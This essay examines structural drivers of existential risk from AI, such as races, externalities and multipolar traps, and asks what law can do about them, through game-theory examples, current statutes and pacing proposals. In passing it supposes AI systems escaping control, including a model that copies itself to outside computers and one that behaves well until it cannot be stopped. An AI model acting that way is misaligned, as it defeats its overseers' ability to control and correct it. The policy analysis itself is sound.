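# Structural causes of existential risk and the limits of legal regulation

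## What a structural cause of existential risk is, and what regulation means here

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) distinguishes four ways humanity could lose its future: it could die out early, survive but never develop much further, reach the height of its technical powers in an incurably bad form, or reach that height in good shape and later ruin itself. Bostrom grants that the concept is partly moral, because calling a future bad is a value judgement. Extinction counts only if it comes early, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

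An existential catastrophe differs from other enormous disasters because it allows no recovery. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when the disaster would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and their examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Aviation authorities learn from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Bostrom concludes that the usual approach of watching what happens, limiting the damage and then improving the rules cannot work for existential risks.

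Natural disasters are a small part of existential risk. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so one is unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. Bostrom expects most of the danger to come from technologies that people have yet to build, such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Malicious or careless people might build something that could end the species, but sensible and well-meaning people might also build it because others are doing so.

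### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts mostly classified the dangers of AI as either accidents or misuse. If a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something, that is an accident, because nobody intended the system to behave that way. Someone who makes a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic video or recording, to defraud people or disrupt an election is misusing a system that works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who did it or the machine that failed. They added a third category, structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions.

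Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI improved data gathering and processing so much that one state could track and perhaps destroy another's missiles and submarines, the second state would have reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely without any machine malfunctioning or anyone misusing one, and the war itself might involve no AI on the battlefield. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

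The same pattern is older than computers. According to one prominent interpretation, European railways helped cause the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that were acting mostly out of defence and uncertainty therefore had little room to wait. The trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

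A risk is structural, rather than belonging under the other two headings, if it would have been much the same even had one person or one system behaved differently. This is often untrue of risks from a malicious user or an incautious engineer, but on this reading it is true of the railways, because another minister in the same position would have faced the same timetable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies nearly the same test, though Dafoe is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support for it. The paper lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks. It leaves structural risks out of its plan on the ground that a developer can do little about dynamics that call for new norms or institutions.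 That admission is notable because it comes from inside a company that takes part in the competition.

The headings overlap, as one fatal crash shows. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that better engineering alone would have left these pressures in place.

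In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant takes the complaint to be that a large share of existential risk may come from negligence, which is not quite accident or misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replies that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber case counts against that reading, because competition explains why the engineers turned off the brake but does not excuse them. Grey and Segerie avoid the difficulty by treating races and failures of coordination as "risk amplifiers", which make every other kind of harm more likely, and this approach seems more useful. A structural driver is therefore a feature of the situation, such as competition or unequal costs, that raises risk even when no actor intends harm or makes a mistake, though it can also contribute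 to a mistake or a crime.

Many specialists take this kind of driver seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 7 per cent if they take pragmatic measures. This fall is among the largest in the study, but Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk rated high to begin with has further to fall, so it may not mean that experts think a race can be controlled. The percentages are averages of what experts believe, and they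 are not estimates of existential risk, since a catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

### Two kinds of driver

An externality is a cost that an action imposes on people other than the person who takes it. Existential risk is an extreme case. Bostrom describes safety from it as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits regardless of who pays. Even a large country that pays for it therefore captures only a small part of the value. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot offer anything in return. A developer with no rivals would still have reason to spend too little on safety, because it would bear only a small fraction of the loss if things went wrong.

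A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor must do something harmful to keep up with its rivals, although all would be better off if none did. The harm falls on the competitors as well as on bystanders. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, described their own position this way. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They know the pressure at first hand, but people in a race also have a motive to say they have no choice.

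Saeri and colleagues describe AI as a case that combines the two drivers. A developer that holds back to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. Fixing one driver does not necessarily fix the other. If all developers agreed on a pace that suited them, none would lose ground by holding back, but the public might still face more risk than it would accept.

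### Law among the other constraints

Regulation can mean almost any form of control, but conventional legal regulation consists only of rules that a state addresses to identifiable persons or firms within its jurisdiction and enforces through licences, inspections, fines, liability or criminal penalties. Its core is law in the traditional sense, which *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes as "an order backed by a threat".

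Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He was writing about the early internet, which many people then believed no government could control, and he replied that they were considering only law. Communities enforce social norms by disapproval, and markets constrain people through prices. Architecture is his term for the physical or technical design of the world, such as a wall, a railway line between two neighbourhoods, or software that asks for a password. Courts and neighbours punish people after they act, whereas prices and walls constrain them at the moment of acting.

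Law can also work through the other three. In Lessig's example, a government that wants people to smoke less can ban cigarettes, which is law acting directly. It can also tax cigarettes to raise their price, pay for advertisements that turn opinion against smoking, or make manufacturers remove some of the nicotine, which changes the product's design.

A government that wanted to slow AI development would face the same choice. It could forbid training runs above a certain size. It could instead tax chips and electricity, or require chips that will not work in very large numbers without a permit. In the last case, the law binds the chip-maker, and the chip's design constrains the developer. So a writer who doubts that law can restrain a technology, and recommends taxes or safer designs instead, may still need a legislature to bring them about, in which case the dispute is about where law should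 act and whom it can reach.

The weak point in the definition is the phrase "within its jurisdiction", which limits the reach of regulation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that legislatures, agencies and courts already use regulation and liability to change the incentives of whole industries inside a country, where the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and skill. But there is no accepted authority that could impose even a perfect scheme between countries.

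### A game with two developers

A small game makes the difference precise. Two developers of a powerful technology, A and B, each choose once between care and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs here are invented. Those in formal race models, discussed later with the evidence on how strong the pressure is, are constructed more carefully. Each payoff represents everything a developer wants, including its own survival, and a higher number is better. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both face more danger. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the careful developer gets 1.

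If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in either case, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and end with 2, when both could have had 3. Neither has miscalculated or wished anyone harm. Promising each other to be careful would not help, because each would do better by breaking the promise whether or not the other kept it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the smallest form of the multipolar trap.

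Now a state fines each developer 1.5 for racing. A lone racer keeps 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by taking care. If both race, each keeps 0.5, less than the 1 a lone careful developer gets. Care is now the better choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and each gets 3. Nobody pays the fine, and both developers are better off than without it, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation of its own industry. Any fine above 1 has this effect if it is certain. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, a fine of 1.5 averages 0.75, and racing is again the better choice. For that fine to work, inspectors would have to catch more than two in three.

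Suppose next that the state can fine only A, because B works abroad. A compares the same numbers as before and chooses care. B faces no fine, so it still gains by racing and does so. A gets 1 and B gets 4. The law has worked on A, the only developer it covers, but A is worse off than with no law, when it got 2, and the less careful developer is now ahead. This case lacks a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, so that none loses ground by obeying it. Bostrom makes the same point about states, arguing that avoiding an arms race may require all of them to take part, since a single defector could cancel what the others achieve. He later built a wider argument on this idea, which he called the vulnerable world.

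In the final case, there are no fines and the lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a lead is worth less than people supposed, or because racing is more dangerous to the racer. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if B races (2 against 1). Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, since neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance game, in which each actor prefers restraint if the others show restraint, and races only for fear that they will not.

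| Result (payoff to A, payoff to B) | No fine | Fine on both | Fine on A only | Lone racer gets 2.5, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B careful | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| A careful, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stable result | Both race | Both careful | A careful, B races | Both careful, or both race |

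In the assurance game, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* from taking care and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q* from racing, so care is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. A developer that would much rather see everyone take care will still race if it thinks its rival is only 50% likely to be careful. Good evidence that the rival will be careful is enough to change its choice, without any threat. This is why verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, matters so much in arguments of this kind.

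In the assurance game, the one-sided fine makes A careful, as before, but B sees this and is careful too, because being careful now gives it 3 rather than 2.5. A country that regulates first can therefore get its rival to be careful as well, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would let its rival take the lead.

Outsiders cannot tell which game states are actually playing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machines' speed. Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, but a government that intended to race regardless would have good reason to claim them too.

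The six views that follow differ largely over which game the developers are playing and who can impose the fine. Those who trust ordinary law believe that a few capable states can reach every developer that matters. Their critics answer that such law will always fine A alone. A third group thinks only international control could extend the fine to every developer. A fourth would change the payoffs by altering the rewards and the technology itself, and a fifth would do so by replacing the competitive order that produces them. On the sixth and most pessimistic view, no one can prevent mutual racing for long.

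## The view that ordinary law can do the job

### Few firms, and a familiar kind of law

People who trust ordinary law point out that few firms build frontier AI systems. Each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, puts the number of American firms that build them at five to ten. These firms have offices, shareholders and very large data centres, so a regulator knows where to find them and has a much easier job than a food inspector or tax collector.

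States also have long practice in controlling technologies that can kill many people. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it. Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, and nobody may run a nuclear power station without a licence. These laws all act before the harm, which matters because, as Bostrom argued, nobody can improve the rules after an extinction. They can also slow an industry considerably. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European approval (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He thinks this is too slow for medicines, but no drug company falls behind its competitors by waiting, because all companies in the same market have to wait.

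The same reasoning applies to AI. A statute covering every frontier developer would work like the fine on both players in the two-developer game. A company that spends three months testing a model falls three months behind a competitor that skips the tests, unless the law makes both of them test. The company also does not have to trust its competitor's promises, because an agency checks them. Amodei therefore wants AI law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing and a power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

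The comparison with aircraft is weakest for the most dangerous AI systems. Engineers know how wings fail because they have studied many failed wings. They have no such record for an AI system more capable than any yet built, so they have no agreed test to show that it can be controlled. Amodei himself opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for such rules, and names four to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

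### The laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also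 order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a different part of the Act, the duties on high-risk uses of AI such as sorting job applications. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties concern how people use AI, so the delay has little effect on the race to build the most capable systems.

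In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to a million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026). Amodei lists both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315 of 2026, among the transparency laws that Anthropic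 helped to pass.

Under California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would authorise private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm.

None of these measures limits the speed of development. The three state laws mainly require disclosure. The EU Act also requires testing and risk reduction, which could delay a release in Europe. A developer that complies with all of them may still train its next model as soon as it has the chips. Supporters of ordinary law can therefore cite these statutes as proof that legislatures can act on frontier AI, but they have not yet shown that a legislature will slow its development.

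The penalties differ greatly in size, and a fine does not deter a company from racing if it is smaller than the gain. A million dollars is less than a millionth of the value of Anthropic, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives as about 1.5 trillion dollars after the company's recent public share offering. The European maximum would be 1.5 billion dollars for a company with sales of 50 billion, which is large enough to matter to the company's finances.

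### Proposals that would set a pace

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several kinds of federal law that members of Congress had put forward by mid-September 2026. The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep a working means of shutting their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act, then only announced, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without supervision.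 Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising an older bill that, in draft, reportedly made companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, which would still be conventional regulation. They define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans.

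In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants development to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Two of the principles are about information. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. They would also have to let in independent evaluators, much as banks let in supervisors, and give them nearly the same access as employees. These checks would take place inside the company because a model can escape control or be stolen before its release.

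Under the principle on testing and auditing, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training if the risk were unacceptable. In June Amodei had asked only for a power over release. The principle on pacing goes further. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards a developer must meet at each one, and it could stop the training of a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combined effect close to a licence to train. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, but according to Parekh he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing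 only slows it. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, in Diario TI, points out that Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say how much the law would slow developers.

The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI builds its own successor without human involvement. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. The company could probably still use the model for safety research during the wait, which the responsible agency could lengthen. This is meant to give human researchers time to understand the new model before it helps shape the next one.

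Amodei adds that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. His position on liability differs from that of SB 813. He also has an obvious interest in the outcome, because the law would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. This doesn't necessarily make him insincere, as the two-developer game showed.

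AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its forecasts, had published a stricter set of options in August, which it says it had little time to refine. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with the measure that is easiest to enforce, a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models. An inspector could check compliance by confirming that a company uses all its computing power to serve customers.

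A looser rule would divide up each company's computing power. For example, at least 70 per cent might have to go to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else, including research on making models stronger. Since an auditor may be unable to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. Few companies would use that share for their most valuable secret work if they had to publish it. The group's alternative would let companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This delay resembles Amodei's waiting period but is three to four and a half times as long.

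Lifland and colleagues would most like a ceiling on risk itself, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work is. They give the example of a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12), so a real ceiling would have to be far lower. No assessor can yet measure such small probabilities, and Lifland and colleagues accept that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse subjective estimates.

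They also believe that Washington could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Others would prepare first. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. They would begin by defining the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous and by building the government's ability to see what companies are doing. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise recommend avoiding heavy rules in the short term while the government learns to regulate competently. Preparing first does less harm if the danger turns out to be small, but it relies on someone recognising when to act and on Congress then acting quickly.

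### Whether dropping the rules buys security

The most common objection to all these plans is that they would give China the lead in AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief behind this objection the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because each month gained adds more to its security than oversight could by removing risks. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that dropping its rules makes a country more secure only if its lead lasts, the rules would have slowed it substantially, and being ahead without safeguards makes it safer on balance. He leaves aside whether states could cooperate instead.

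He argues that a lead in AI does not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, because AI is software and spreads quickly. A country that deregulates therefore gives up lasting protection for an advantage of a few months. The figures are from early 2025, and a gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lead in time or power, but later estimates also suggest a short lead. Parekh (2026) reports in another instalment of *AI* that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

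Abiri also denies that rules slow innovation much. Companies tell researchers that clear rules simplify their work, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is a good defence of disclosure and testing rules, but it doesn't support a waiting period or a limit on training, whose purpose is to slow developers down.

His argument about security covers three periods. In the near term, a country without rules is more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, unchecked models could help small groups make biological weapons, which only a few state laboratories can do now. In the long term, countries racing to build AI more capable than people may deploy systems that nobody can control. Each country's attempt to gain an advantage leaves all of them more vulnerable, hence the title.

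Abiri's advice to regulate whatever other countries do is right only if care is the better choice even against a rival that races, which it is not in the two-developer game. It may well be the better choice for near-term harms. Rules against careless deployment protect Americans from American systems whatever China does, and a model that an American company never releases cannot help an American terrorist. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. An uncontrollable system built in Shanghai would threaten people in Chicago as much as one built in California, so American restraint removes only the American share of the danger. And if China is only months behind, a long American delay might let it reach the dangerous stage first.

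How much this matters depends on whether Chinese companies follow American ones or could overtake them. Lifland and colleagues expect American rules to slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy consistent with this: accept a lag of a year or two in models, keep the gap small by smuggling chips and stealing advances, and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner.

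Hot Air, a conservative opinion site that opposes Amodei's plan, argues that China is much closer. It cites a Chinese model that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's flagship on one index, and a paper in which 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities describe a route to AI that improves itself. The paper is evidence that some people in China take self-improvement seriously, but a plan is far from a working system. The close score isn't conclusive either, because a company can nearly match the leader by copying and still be unable to overtake it.

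Copying explains why China might not overtake a slower United States, but China could still catch up. A single 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead if it delayed American progress by the full 90 days and China did not slow down at all. Both conditions exaggerate the loss, since other research would continue during the wait and China would have less to copy. But the wait would apply again to each much stronger model, so the United States would have to renew or protect its lead. Amodei therefore combines his domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China and limits on its remote use of data centres, as Diario TI reports.

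### Political will, enforcement and reach

A law that sets the pace of AI development needs a majority of legislators who want it, and in the United States it probably needs the president's support as well. In September Donald Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that his administration has also resisted state laws on frontier AI. The November 2026 elections changed the makeup of Congress, but Trump can still veto bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so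 they would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives.

The public supports AI regulation more strongly than politicians do. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly. He thinks the best early chances for legislation are measures that both parties already support, such as protecting models from theft, and AI rules attached to bills that Congress has to pass. However, people who support "safety rules" in a poll may not support a particular limit once it is contested, and the measures that pass most easily may be those that don't slow any developer down.

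Enforcement depends on details that sound minor, such as deadlines and definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which the government's AI testing centre must evaluate each model before release. The centre cannot block a release, and if it misses its deadline the developer may go ahead. If the centre were understaffed, the compulsory test would therefore only delay release briefly. The institute also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents it covers. Similarly, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that Europe's duty to report serious AI incidents rests on a definition whose scope is legally uncertain.

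Even a well-staffed agency could end up with little more than paperwork. The AI commentator thezvi supports compulsory risk reports and has found the existing ones revealing, but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't evade. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy. Embedded evaluators would help because they can compare the documents with what engineers do. They would also raise the chance of catching a violation, so the same fine would deter more.

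Even a perfectly enforced American law would bind only developers within reach of American courts. A law can reach further by making compliance a condition of selling in a large market, as the EU Act does, but this wouldn't constrain a government that secretly trains a model for its own army. Chip controls also have effects abroad, because restricting exporters at home creates shortages in other countries. Both methods provide more time, and how much is needed depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. A domestic law backed by chip controls might be enough if that takes a year, but if it takes ten, the United States would need China to accept similar limits long before then. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues want domestic pacing to become international as early as possible.

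## The view that ordinary law fails for structural reasons

Many critics of ordinary law think it would fall short even if voters replaced an unwilling president and Congress paid for more inspectors, because legislators tend to act only after they have seen a harm, courts cannot collect more than a wrongdoer owns, and neither has much power abroad. They add that the largest companies may shape the rules for their own benefit, and that competition law may stop those companies from slowing down together.

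### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Governments now know far more about the harm cars do, but millions of people live in places where they need one.

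Dependence on AI is growing too. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that states are building AI into their basic functions in ways that make it increasingly hard to withdraw. He expects governments to eventually treat AI as too big to fail, as they did the banks in 2008. But nobody depends on a model that hasn't been built, so a state could block the next, more dangerous system while keeping the ones it already uses. The other half of the dilemma is more serious for AI, because people may be as wrong about the dangers of the next system as the commission was about cars.

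Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called the lag of law behind technology the "pacing problem" in a 2011 book he edited with two colleagues. He gave two causes. Legislators write statutes for the technology that exists at the time, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. If some capability doubled every six months and a statute took two years to pass, the models it governed when it passed would be sixteen times as capable as those legislators had studied.

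Marchant and others propose adaptive rules. A statute can state a goal and let an agency set and revise the details, such as the amount of computing power above which a model needs testing. It can also include a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators who are uncertain about a risk may accept a stricter rule if they know that a mistaken one will expire. But a good rule also expires if the legislature is deadlocked, and companies that dislike it need only prevent a vote. For very dangerous systems, it would be safer to reverse the default, so that a restriction continues until a developer shows that it is no longer necessary.

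Capability thresholds like those Amodei proposes also deal with much of Marchant's problem, because legislators decide what to do about a dangerous model before anyone has built it. They deal with Collingridge's problem only if someone can identify the dangerous capability in advance and test for it.

Governments can also act quickly by using existing laws. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that a government that relies on laws written for other purposes builds up a "regulatory debt", like a programmer who keeps patching bad code, and they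 want Congress to create an expert agency instead. The June episode weakens the claim that states are always too slow, but it also shows how easily officials can reverse a restriction that rests on their discretion.

### Harm larger than the company

Liability is supposed to make companies careful without anyone telling them how. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this reason weakens when the harm exceeds the company's assets. A court may award more, but the company cannot pay it, so it ignores the excess when deciding how careful to be.

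Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to train a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion (0.01 × $100 trillion). The company cannot lose more than its whole value, so it expects to pay at most $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion), a hundredth of the expected harm. If a safety measure would remove the risk for $50 billion, society would gain $950 billion, but the company would be spending $50 billion to save $10 billion. Liability also gives the company no reason to pay for a measure that would shrink the disaster from $100 trillion to $2 trillion, because either would bankrupt it.

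These invented figures overstate the effect of liability because they depend on a court surviving to hear the case. After an extinction there would be no claimants, and the company would pay nothing. Its owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of the loss.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts the problem and suggests a way around it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would make developers pay for a possible disaster before it happened, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a model did limited harm but could easily have done far more. Courts would not have to find malice or recklessness first, as American courts usually must now. If a model copied itself to outside computers and did $1 million in damage before engineers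 stopped it, the developer would pay for that damage and for a share of the catastrophe the model could have caused.

The size of that share depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. With a thousand near misses for every $100 trillion catastrophe, courts would have to award $100 billion each time to make developers bear the full cost, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay that. With only ten, they would have to award $10 trillion each time, and the company would again be judgment-proof. Weil's scheme therefore suits dangers that produce many near misses, but would do little about a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

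American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that courts should rarely award punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation, so punitive damages for $1 million of harm would usually have to stay below $10 million. An earlier ruling let courts consider harm that might have occurred, which gives Weil some basis for a larger figure, but an award of $100 billion would extend that ruling enormously.

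Weil would also make developers carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. This would increase the money available to victims, and an insurer that might lose billions would have reason to inspect a developer's work and charge careless companies more. But insurers could not pay $100 trillion either, and they have no past claims to base a price on. In the American nuclear industry, where a possible accident is also too large to insure, reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common fund, but the law caps what they owe beyond that.

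The judgment-proof problem is a strong objection to relying on liability but a weak one to licences and inspections. In a 1984 article, Shavell himself listed a company's inability to pay for the harm it causes among the reasons to regulate safety in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. If a company is sure to be fined for breaking a safety rule, the fine only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking it, however large the disaster the rule is meant to prevent. For example, a fine of $6 billion is enough to deter a company that would gain $5 billion by skipping a compulsory test, and a company worth $1 trillion can pay that.

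### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

Safety law often follows a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than a hundred people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Bostrom pointed out that an extinction cannot lead to better law in this way.

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, examined why governments neglect such dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. Politicians who pay for protection leave office before it proves useful. Posner also suggested judging spending by dividing it by the possible loss when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. A government that spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $100 trillion loss is acting as if its spending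 removed a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. If experts think the avoidable risk is a hundred times larger, the government is probably spending too little.

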